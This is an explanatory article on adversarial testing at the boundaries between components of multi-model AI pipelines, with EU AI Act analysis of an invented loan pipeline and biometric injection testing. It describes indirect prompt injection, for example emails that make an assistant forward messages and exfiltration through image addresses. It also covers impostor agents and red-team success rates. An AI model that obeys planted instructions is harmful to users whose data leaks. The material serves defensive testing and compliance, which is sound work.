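# Adversarial testing at component boundaries in multi-model AI pipelines

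## What a multi-model pipeline is and where its boundaries lie

Adversarial testing at component boundaries means attacking an AI system at the points where one of its parts passes data to another. Many AI systems consist of several models and programs, and an attack can enter or take effect between them. In a road camera system, for example, one model finds the cars and people in each frame. Ordinary software cuts out each car and sends the picture to a second model, which reads the number plate, while pictures of people go to a third model. A last module gathers the results into a summary. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked a traffic system of this design in *AESOP*. They note that most machine-learning systems in production still have this form, including those for video analytics, driving and content moderation.

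A multi-model pipeline is a system in which two or more models, with ordinary software between them, process a task in sequence or by delegation. A component is one model, filter, tool or program in the pipeline that an engineer can test by itself. A boundary is a point where data or instructions pass from one component to another, or into or out of the pipeline. Upstream of a boundary means earlier in the flow of data, and downstream means later. For example, the camera is upstream of the boundary between the car detector and the plate reader, and the summary is downstream.

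Multi-model pipelines are a type of compound AI system, the name that *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gave to systems that tackle a task with several interacting components. These components may be repeated calls to one model, search tools or other programs. Developers add a search component to bring in documents newer than the model's training data, and an output filter to get more control than training alone gives. Each added component also creates at least one new boundary.

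### The kinds of boundary

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines failure at a boundary in terms of contracts. Each interface has a contract that sets how far to trust what arrives, what authority it carries, which capabilities it may call on, and which stored state it may change. A transfer is a violation only when it exceeds the contract, as when the system follows instructions in a web page that it should only read for information. Where nobody has written a contract down, the builders have still assumed something about what will arrive, and that assumption is the natural target for a tester.

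Jing and colleagues distinguish five boundaries around an agent (a language model that can use tools). A broader classification that also covers sensors, chains of ordinary models and human readers has seven kinds of boundary.

Pixels, sound or other readings cross the boundary from sensor to model. The builders assume that the readings show the scene in front of the sensor and that nobody has arranged the scene to fool the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions stop signs that a model mistook for speed-limit signs and people in glasses whom a model misidentified in high-security settings.

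In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component picks passages from a document store that fit the user's question and places them in a language model's input. The design treats the text crossing this boundary as accurate and as reference material only. An attacker can exploit the first assumption by planting false facts and the second by planting instructions. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single crafted document in the store served several different attack goals.

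One model may pass the next a label, a score, a cropped image or a written summary. The downstream model usually receives nothing else, so the builders assume that the message contains everything it needs. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this assumption is wrong even without an attacker. They split mathematics problems over four calls to the same language model. In one version, each stage received only the previous stage's output, and in the other it also received the original problem. Google's gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of 200 problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second. A single call solved 79.5%.

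Much of the loss came from what one stage's prompt asked for. In a related three-stage pipeline, the first prompt asked for a list of the quantities and the question. When Bu and colleagues also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. An attack test at such a boundary therefore needs a comparison run without the attack, or the tester will attribute ordinary loss to the attack.

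Data flow both ways between an agent and a tool. The agent sends a request, such as a database query or an email to send, and the tool is designed as if the request reflects what the user wanted. The tool returns a result, which is added to the same text as the agent's instructions. The tool's description also passes to the model, which reads it before making any call, and Jing and colleagues point out that these descriptions can influence which tool the model picks.

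Agents also pass work to each other. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, its sub-agents, and what crosses between them includes tasks, results, reports of completion and confidence scores. Here the unstated assumptions are unusually many:

- Sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independent verification, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).
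- Current frameworks recognise an agent by its position in the workflow and ask for no credential, as Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, explain. After a failed call and a retry, whichever process answers in that position counts as the agent.
- An approval agent may treat an upstream agent's confidence score as independent validation, a weakness that *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists. The score comes from the very component whose work needs approval.
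- Models appear to apply different security policies to requests from other agents than to requests from people, as *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports.

A message's text does not always show whether its sender had the authority to send it. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives the example of a university course where the instructor's agent is allowed to tell the other agents that a deadline has moved, but a student's agent may not be. The two agents could send identical messages, so the recipient needs to know who is entitled to announce what, which depends on the deployment.

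Answers, summaries, alerts and recommendations cross the boundary from model to person. Readers tend to assume that a summary represents its sources fairly, but they often cannot see those sources. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that make a system summarise its sources wrongly or hide some of them from the user. These attacks matter most where the person is supposed to be the safeguard, because a reviewer can check only what the system shows them.

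The last boundary is between the model and the outside network. Requests for web pages, links and images cross it, and the addresses in those requests can carry data, even though a design may treat them as routine traffic. If an attacker gets a model to write private text into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the server receives that text as soon as the user's chat window loads the image. Vassilev and colleagues list image loading as one possible way to extract data.

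### The terms of testing

Adversarial testing differs from ordinary testing in how the tester finds inputs. An ordinary test of the traffic camera would use typical frames, while an adversarial tester alters a frame, keeping it natural-looking, until the detector reports cars that are not there.

Several of the boundaries above are open to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content a language model reads. It works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that causes an email assistant to forward the user's other messages to an attacker who never uses the assistant.

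An attack scenario is a test case that states who attacks, what they control, where they enter and what counts as success. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious task hidden in data the agent will encounter while doing it. One of its malicious tasks is to send a two-factor authentication code to a stranger. In the full scenario, the attacker could be an outsider who controls one email, enters when the agent opens the inbox, and succeeds if the agent sends out the code.

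The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the stated goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the models with low rates were successfully attacked at least once, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In NIST's 2025 experiments, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%.

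In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back from the development work. The model is long out of date, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust results from a fixed list of old attacks.

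A control's false-rejection rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly blocks. For example, a bank's filter makes a false rejection if it stops a customer's email because it contains the words "ignore my last message". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets a target below 5% for refusals of harmless prompts. That may be tolerable for one model, but false rejections accumulate along a pipeline. Four controls in a row that each independently block 5% of legitimate inputs would together block about 18.5%.

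### Two ways a single-model result can mislead

All these measures can describe one component or the whole pipeline. A system-level effect is a change in what the whole pipeline does, rather than an error in one component. Tests of a single model can overestimate or underestimate system-level effects.

A later component may absorb the error, in which case the single-model result makes the system look worse than it is. For example, driving software may steer the same way even if its detector misreads one frame. Whether absorption happens depends on the layout. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers an orchestrator that receives one faulty result. The error may stay where it began if the orchestrator compares its workers' results against independent evidence, but it spreads to all the workers if the orchestrator broadcasts the faulty premise. Including a reviewer does not guarantee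 absorption either. In the ten-agent pipeline that Bappy and colleagues attacked, later review agents filtered out part of what impostor agents had sent, but the best recovery rate for any model and attack was 22%.

A later component may also turn a harmless output into a harmful action, in which case testing the model alone makes the system look safer than it is. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A tester with access only to the model can see the text but not the database.

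The traffic camera shows the same thing without a language model. If a doctored frame makes the detector report 80 nonexistent cars, the plate reader receives 80 pictures, each of which leads to further queries and messages. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as processing a person, so an attacker who knows the layout will fake cars. Li and colleagues found that faking cars multiplied the pipeline's computation by 1,254, compared with 41 for faking people. Across their experiments, the best attack designed for a single model reached a factor of 117, while the best attack that first chose a route through the pipeline reached 2,407. The five basic pipelines ran on untrained models, so the figures measure computation and do not measure accuracy. In a more realistic version, limits on the queues between components kept the system running, but only because it silently dropped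 96.7% of detections.

Evidence about components, even with some integration tests added, does not settle claims about a whole system, because system failures often arise from how the planner, memory, tools and users interact. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) calls this problem a decomposition mismatch. Boundary tests have the same limit. Even if a boundary holds when tested alone, a failure can start elsewhere and cross several boundaries before it does damage. Testers therefore also have to follow the attack to the end of the pipeline.

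### When a boundary is compliance-critical

Some boundaries deserve more adversarial testing than others. A boundary is "compliance-critical" if a failure there would breach a legal or regulatory duty. This is an analyst's term and is not defined in law. To find such boundaries, an analyst starts with the duty, identifies the decision, action or record it governs, and works upstream to each boundary where bad data could change that outcome.

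The label therefore depends on what the pipeline is for. If a road authority uses the camera only to count cars, a misread plate makes a statistic less accurate. If it uses the same camera and models to fine drivers, the same attack can send a penalty to the wrong person, and duties about accurate records or fair procedure may apply. A human check can also change the analysis if the reviewer sees enough. An officer who compares each plate number with the original photograph may catch the error. If the officer sees only the typed number, the boundary between the pipeline and the officer is itself compliance-critical, because the pipeline doesn't pass on the photograph needed to catch the error.

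## A loan-decision pipeline under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies most of its testing requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. Evaluating a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under Annex III, so many boundaries in a lending pipeline are critical to compliance.

In this invented example, applicants for a personal loan upload payslips and bank statements to a bank, and a document reader turns the images into text. An extraction model picks out income and debts. A scoring model turns those figures into a credit score, and a language model drafts an explanation of the result. A loan officer reads the score and the draft and decides whether to grant the loan. The bank trained the scoring model itself. It buys the document reader from one supplier, and both extraction and drafting run on a large general-purpose language model from another.

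The attack is also hypothetical. The sender of a bank transfer chooses its reference text, so anyone who knows an account number can add text to the owner's statement. Suppose the applicant earns €3,000 a month and repays €300 of debt. A former partner sends the applicant one cent with a reference describing a €900 monthly repayment on a private loan. The extraction model adds this false debt, which raises repayments from 10% of income to 40%. The scoring model returns a low score, and the drafting model explains that repayments take up too much income. The officer sees the score and the explanation but not the statement, and refuses the loan.

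Only the extraction model made a mistake, and tests on ordinary statements would not reveal it. The document reader copied the page correctly, and the scoring and drafting models gave correct results for the figures they received.

Under the Act, the bank is both a "provider" and a "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

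### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The legislators' stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

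The European Commission had proposed tying the start date to a decision that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations. The bank's duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

If the bank puts its pipeline into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) It's unclear what counts as a significant change to a pipeline. Replacing the extraction model probably counts. But a supplier may also update a model it hosts, which could change the extracted figures while the bank's own design stays the same. The amending regulation contains no test for such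 cases.

### What each duty means at a boundary

The July changes did not change the wording of the main testing duties, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse arising from interaction with other AI systems. The bank is using its pipeline as intended when the planted payment reference arrives, so it can't dismiss the attack as someone else's misuse.

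The provider must test the system before putting it into service, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The Act gives no figures. The bank might decide, for example, that planted references may change the outcome in at most one attempt in 200, and that its defences may wrongly block at most 1% of honest applications. It also needs to specify whether a threshold for attacks limits changes at a component boundary, such as to the debt total, or changes to the final loan decision. These rates can differ because many applicants are far from the cut-off. An attack that changes the debt total in 10% of attempts may change the loan decision in only 2%.

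Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. They include a description of how the software components feed into each other, and test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The Act does not require a separate report for each boundary, but an inspector can compare the description with the test reports and see which connections the bank never tested.

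Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how it operates. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the input data that led to a match, but has no such list for credit scoring. If the bank logs only the final score, nobody can later tell whether the false debt came from the document, the reader or the extraction model. The bank needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and which components handled it. This record would show that the €900 came from the reference on a one-cent transfer.

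Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The loan officer in the example can override the score but has no way to notice the anomaly. The bank could test this boundary by mixing doctored cases into the officers' normal work and counting how many they catch. If they catch few, showing them the statement line behind each debt may help more than further training.

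Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must also be as resilient as possible to accidental errors, faults and inconsistencies. For example, three thousand is written as "3.000" in German documents, and a document reader set up for English might pass on an income of €3. An honest applicant would then be refused even though no one had attacked the system.

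Article 15(5) also requires resilience against attacks by unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists poisoned training data and pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The former partner is clearly a third party. Applicants who hide text in their own payslips are a less clear case, because the bank has invited them to upload documents. But it hasn't authorised them to manipulate the score, and a bank that left such attacks out of its tests would be relying on a very narrow reading of the article.

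A successful attack does not by itself prove that the bank breached the Act, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of security and no system is unbreakable. The bank's defence is much weaker if it never considered the boundary, or if it found the weakness and did nothing.

Article 86 also lets a refused applicant ask the deployer, here the bank, to explain the decision. Compliance therefore depends on what the scoring model passes to the drafting model. If it passes only a score of 480, any reasons in the draft will be guesses. The drafting model's input should include the factors that lowered the score, and the bank should test whether the draft reports them accurately.

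The table shows where a failure in the invented pipeline could breach each duty.

| Duty | Main boundaries | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | All, starting where documents enter | The bank tests every model on clean statements and never tries a planted payment reference |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | All connections between components | The file contains signed reports on each model but none on the path from statement to decision |
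| Logging (Article 12) | Reader to extraction model; extraction model to scoring model | The log keeps the debt total but not the statement lines behind it |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Scoring and drafting models to loan officer | The officer sees a fluent explanation and no source document |
| Resilience to errors (Article 15(4)) | Reader to extraction model; extraction model to scoring model | An income of "3.000" becomes €3 |
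| Resilience to attacks (Article 15(5)) | Documents to reader; reader to extraction model | A stranger's payment reference becomes a debt |
| Agreements with suppliers (Article 25(4)) | Into and out of each bought component | The contract gives the bank no right to run attack tests |
| Reassessment after a substantial modification | Both sides of the changed component | A new extraction model reports yearly income to a scoring model that expects monthly income |
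| Explanation of the decision (Article 86) | Scoring model to drafting model; bank to applicant | The drafting model invents a reason for the refusal |

### Bought components and later changes

Suppliers hold much of the information that the bank needs for its tests. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, explains that the aim is to let providers that depend on other companies' components comply fully with the Act.

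The July amendment added AI models by name to the supplies the agreement must cover and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under Article 99(4). In April, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had described the plan as extending cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models.

The Act leaves the contents of the agreement largely to the two companies. For boundary testing, the bank would want permission to attack the supplier's model, a list of known weaknesses and notice before each update. Permission matters because the supplier's ordinary terms of use may forbid attacks. The bank would also want the old version to stay available for a while after each update, so that it can compare how both versions respond to the same attacks.

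A company takes over the role of provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, as the European Commission's *Article 25* summarises. For example, a bank might buy a customer-service assistant and turn it into a lending tool. In these cases, the European Union's amended text specifically requires the original provider to hand over adequate technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

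However, the original provider has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the supplier's terms may therefore be enough to remove the bank's claim to test access, so it makes sense to check the terms before buying the assistant. The bank would still have to test the lending tool as its new provider.

After a substantial modification, a system needs a new conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance, such as retraining the scoring model every month within set limits.

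Replacing one component can break a boundary even if the new component is better on its own. Suppose the bank installs an extraction model that makes fewer mistakes but reports yearly income, while the scoring model still treats the figure as monthly income. The applicant who repays €300 out of €3,000 a month now seems to repay less than 1% of income, and so do many people who can't afford a loan. After any replacement, the bank should therefore rerun the tests on both sides of the new component and at the end of the pipeline.

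### Testing a model and testing a system

Article 55 separately requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers must evaluate these models, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests, to identify and reduce systemic risks. Unlike the high-risk duties, this duty has applied since August 2025.

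Article 15 addresses a different kind of harm and covers the complete high-risk system when used as its provider intends. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, therefore treats the requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models separately. It interprets robustness and cybersecurity in both cases as resilience against disruptions to performance, and warns that recent machine-learning findings may make the provisions hard to apply.

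If the supplier of the bank's language model has fully complied with Article 55, it may have tested whether the model helps people make weapons or attack computer networks. But it has no reason to know that a bank will feed the model payment references and treat the answers as debts. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale along the value chain, so a weakness that let planted text change decisions at hundreds of lenders might qualify, but an error in how one bank connects its models would not.

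Article 55 does not cover the document reader, because it is a specialised model. Its supplier may have tested it on blurred scans and odd fonts. Whether the reader should pass on text too small or faint for a person to see depends on the next component, and the supplier may never have considered that question.

The provider of the high-risk system, here the bank, is responsible for testing these connections. It can use a supplier's results to choose its attacks, but it can't submit those results in place of its own tests. If a software company sold the whole pipeline as a lending product, that company would be the provider and would have to test it. The bank would then be only a deployer, unless it rebranded the product or modified it substantially, for example by connecting a document reader that the seller had never assessed.

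For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody independent has to review the boundary tests before launch. After launch, different authorities see different parts of the evidence. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities continue to supervise AI systems used by financial institutions. An inspector investigating the false debt could demand the bank's test reports but might need the AI Office's help to learn what the model's supplier knew.

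### The harmonised standards

The Act sets goals and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Official Journal lists such a standard, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

The draft standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The two European standards bodies sent it to their members for comment in May 2026. The public comment period in Germany ran until 15 July, according to the draft's listing by DIN, the German standards institute (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

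Some of the draft's definitions fit pipelines well. The draft covers indirect prompt injection through documents, web pages and retrieved information. Its definition of data poisoning also includes data that a model receives in use, so it may cover a false debt in a payment reference even if the reference contains no instruction. The draft's security measures include some that limit how far an attack spreads.

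The draft's chapter on testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. It also has a clause on "composite and red-team testing", where a bank would look for guidance on testing several components together. Judging from the table of contents, this clause is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain a method for each kind of boundary.

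The draft standard, prEN 18282, does not cover conventional cybersecurity. If an intruder changes a debt total in the message queue between the extraction and scoring models, the weakness may be an ordinary missing access control, which other standards cover. The effect on the applicant is the same as with the planted reference. Under Recital 76 of the Act, providers should also take account of the underlying computer infrastructure where appropriate. A bank that follows only prEN 18282 could therefore leave one type of attack on this boundary untested.

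Under the amended AI Act, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A company that sells lending software may be able to use this option, but a bank that builds a pipeline only for itself probably can't, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products made available on the market.

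Other relevant standards were also drafts in May 2026, including CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Their draft on quality management, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out for comment in October 2025, with publication listed for 31 January 2027.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let standards skip the final formal vote if the comment stage went well. Any comments would then be addressed only in the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, a request for more detail on composite testing would not change the first edition, which banks will use to prepare for December 2027.

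### Does the Act already cover integration?

One view is that the Act does not address the risks of integration in enough detail. CERRE observes that real AI value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act defines. The attacks named in Article 15(5) concern training data, models and their inputs, and none clearly covers a correct output from one component misleading the next. The Act also does not set a minimum set of boundary tests. One bank could test the full path from statement to decision while another tested its four models separately, and each could sign a report that it had met its own thresholds.

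The opposing view is that a duty on the whole system already covers the connections between its components. Article 9 requires tests of the "high-risk AI system", and Article 15 requires that system to withstand errors and attacks. Article 15(5) only requires providers to include measures against the attacks it lists "where appropriate", so the list isn't exhaustive. Annex IV requires a description of how the components feed into each other. A fixed list of boundary tests could also become outdated quickly, since pipelines differ and developers keep changing them.

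This second argument depends on where the high-risk system begins and ends. A bank would struggle to argue that only the scoring model evaluates creditworthiness and that the extraction model is an office tool, because the extraction model supplies the figures used to calculate the score and Article 25(4) expressly covers models integrated in a high-risk system. The bank could more plausibly call the drafting model an office tool, since it starts work after the score exists. But the loan officer relies on the draft when making the decision, so the draft affects whether human oversight works.

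The second view is stronger on who is responsible. A bank that tests only its components has not shown that its system meets Articles 9 and 15, and the lack of a list doesn't excuse it. But the first view is right that, in practice, a careful bank can't tell in advance how much boundary testing an authority will accept as enough. The Commission has to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which could help if they included a worked example of a pipeline built from several companies' models.

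### Bank guidance in the United States

US bank regulators address interactions between models more directly, but in guidance that is not binding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, advises banks to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk includes risk from dependencies among models and from shared data or assumptions. The guidance also advises banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. In an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring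 models and announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI. The joint guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving banks to choose suitable controls for them. If the invented bank were American, the guidance would cover its scoring model but not the language model that supplies the income and debts.

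## Remote identity checks: attacks between the camera and the face model

Before a bank lends to someone who applies online, it has to establish who that person is. Many companies do this with a remote identity check, in which the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software checks whether the two belong to the same person. Carta explains in *Injection attack* (2025) that EU rules against money laundering and the revised eIDAS regulation on digital identity have sped up the adoption of these checks in banking, insurance, health care and government. If an impostor gets through, the bank may have failed in its duty to identify its customers, so several boundaries in this pipeline are critical to compliance.

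The pipeline starts with capture software in an app or web page, which guides the applicant and saves the pictures. A liveness detector checks whether the selfie shows a living person in front of the camera rather than a printed photo, a mask or a screen. A face matcher compares the selfie with the portrait on the document, and a document validator checks whether the document is genuine. Decision software then combines the results and accepts the applicant, rejects them or passes the case to a person. In some services, staff review only the low-scoring cases, while in others they review every case or interview the applicant by video.

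The camera belongs to the applicant. Everything the bank learns about the applicant's face therefore comes through a device that an attacker may control.

### The nine points of attack

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 contains a diagram of a generic biometric system with nine numbered points of attack. Carta, who directs a testing laboratory, labels them as follows.

| Point | Where it lies | What the attacker does |
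|---|---|---|
| 1 | Into the capture device | Shows the camera a mask, a printed photo or a screen |
| 2 | Between capture and signal processing | Replaces the captured picture with another |
| 3 | Signal processing | Takes over the software that extracts facial features |
| 4 | Between signal processing and matching | Modifies the extracted features, called the probe |
| 5 | Matching | Takes over the software that compares the two faces |
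| 6 | Data storage | Changes the database of stored faces |
| 7 | Between storage and matching | Modifies the stored face, called the reference, on its way to the matcher |
| 8 | Between matching and decision | Modifies the similarity score |
| 9 | Between decision and application | Changes the decision, for example from "reject" to "accept" |

Points 3, 5 and 6 lie inside components, and the other six are boundaries.

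The diagram only partly fits a remote identity check. Its reference face comes from storage, as it does when an employee enrols once and then uses a face scanner every morning. In a remote check, the reference is the portrait on a document that the applicant has just photographed, so an attacker can supply both faces. If a fraudster pastes their own portrait into a picture of someone else's driving licence, the matcher will correctly report a match, and only the document validator can stop them. The diagram has no document validator or liveness detector, so a tester who uses it to plan attacks has to add the boundaries around both, such as the one where the liveness result reaches the decision software.

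Testing standards cover only points 1 and 2 of the diagram. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers point 1, while the European specification CEN/TS 18099 and the draft international standard ISO/IEC 25456 cover point 2. The two documents on point 2 exclude the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms. A company that holds certificates for both points still needs ordinary security testing for points 3 to 9 and the cryptographic mechanisms.

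### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

In a presentation attack (type 1 in the diagram), the attacker shows something to the camera. In an injection attack (type 2), the attacker replaces the captured picture before the software extracts features.

One way to inject a picture is to install virtual camera software on a computer. A web page treats this software as an ordinary webcam. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes how an impostor can use it to play prepared pictures or videos of the victim, or to put the victim's face over their own in video from a real camera before passing the video on.

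The attacker can also leave the real camera in place and swap the picture on its way to the next component. In "hooking", a program intercepts the app's request for the camera picture and returns a different one. This usually takes more skill. The working draft of ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), notes that an attacker on a phone may need to remove the operating system's restrictions and reverse-engineer the app. Alternatively, the attacker can run the app in a phone emulator on a computer.

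A liveness detector that passes presentation tests may still fail against injection, because the two attacks leave different evidence. A fraudster with a good deepfake video would normally have to show it to the camera on a screen, and Carta says that the best liveness detectors easily recognise screens. Injecting the same video reduces picture quality little or not at all and involves no screen, so the detector has to judge the face alone. If it stopped every attack in the laboratory by spotting paper and screens, that result is almost no evidence that it can spot a forged face.

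Presentation tests, such as holding a mask in front of a phone, also don't check the connection between the camera and the face model, so they don't show whether the app would accept a virtual camera.

Some defences help against both attacks. A detector may pick up blur around the mouth or eyes of a synthetic face, and a recorded video can't respond to an unexpected request to turn the head. The ISO/IEC draft recommends random challenges for this reason. If the only possible sequences are "left, then right" and "right, then left", an attacker can prepare both videos. With more than a hundred sequences, that becomes impractical. However, a live face swap copies the attacker's movements, including head turns. Random challenges therefore push attackers from prepared fakes to live ones, which usually have more visible flaws.

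The draft recommends defending against both the injection method, for example by detecting virtual cameras, and the forged picture. An attacker then needs both a working injection method and a convincing forgery.

### The two standards for injection testing

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) is a technical specification, which ranks below a full European standard. CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. After two years, CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full standard.

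An Irish standards shop still listed CEN's 2024 specification as the current edition in May 2026. Later versions, dated 2025 and 2026, seem to be national adoptions of the same text. The 2025 Slovenian version is identical to it, and the Swedish version, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), is a first edition with the same number of pages.

ISO/IEC 25456 builds on the European text but is at a much earlier stage. The first working draft is dated 14 April 2025, and its comment period ended that June. ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft in June 2026. Publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

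Both documents define three levels of testing and rate an attack by the effort it takes. The details below come from the April 2025 draft and may change before publication.

### How the draft chooses and runs attacks

An evaluation starts with a "security target", a document that describes the product, what it protects, which threats the test covers and which defences should stop them. The developer may write this document and could leave out the product's weak points. To guard against this, the draft requires the laboratory to check that the security target covers all existing threats. At the two higher levels, the laboratory must also use attacks that the document doesn't list.

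The draft defines an attack type as an injection method combined with a class of forged sample. For example, a virtual camera combined with face-swap videos made with one program is one attack type, and hooking combined with the same videos is another. This definition suits boundary testing because the injection method tests whether the connection accepts foreign data, and the forged sample tests whether the next component treats that data as genuine.

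At the lowest level, Basic, developers can assess their own product, or a laboratory can spend two or three days on it. The Substantial level requires at least two injection methods, 10 classes of forged sample and 25 person-days of work. The High level requires at least three methods, 15 classes and 30 person-days.

A laboratory can meet these minimums without trying every combination of method and class. Two methods and ten classes make 20 possible attack types, but the draft requires only ten. A laboratory could try nine classes through a virtual camera and the tenth through hooking, and never learn whether the first nine would have worked through hooking.

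The laboratory first checks whether it can inject anything. If it can't get any method to work in the time available, it doesn't have to create forged samples. This saves money, but a pass on these grounds shows only that the product's first defence held for about five weeks of work. How the liveness detector would respond if an attacker later found a way in remains unknown.

### Rating the effort

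When an attack succeeds, the laboratory rates the difficulty of two phases. Discovery is creating the attack and making it succeed once. Exploitation is repeating it under real conditions, using the tools and knowledge from discovery. The laboratory scores each phase on seven criteria and then adds up all the points.

The table applies the draft's points to two invented attacks on a banking app. In attack A, a specialist in mobile apps spends 15 days building a hook that injects a face-swap video, using a photo from the victim's social media. Anyone reasonably familiar with such products can then repeat the attack in half a day. Attack B takes 40 days and requires experts in two unrelated fields. It also requires a special 3D camera, documents the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement, and footage the attacker must meet the victim to get.

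| Criterion | A: discovery | A: exploitation | B: discovery | B: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Access to the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Supervision during the check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 25 | 18 |

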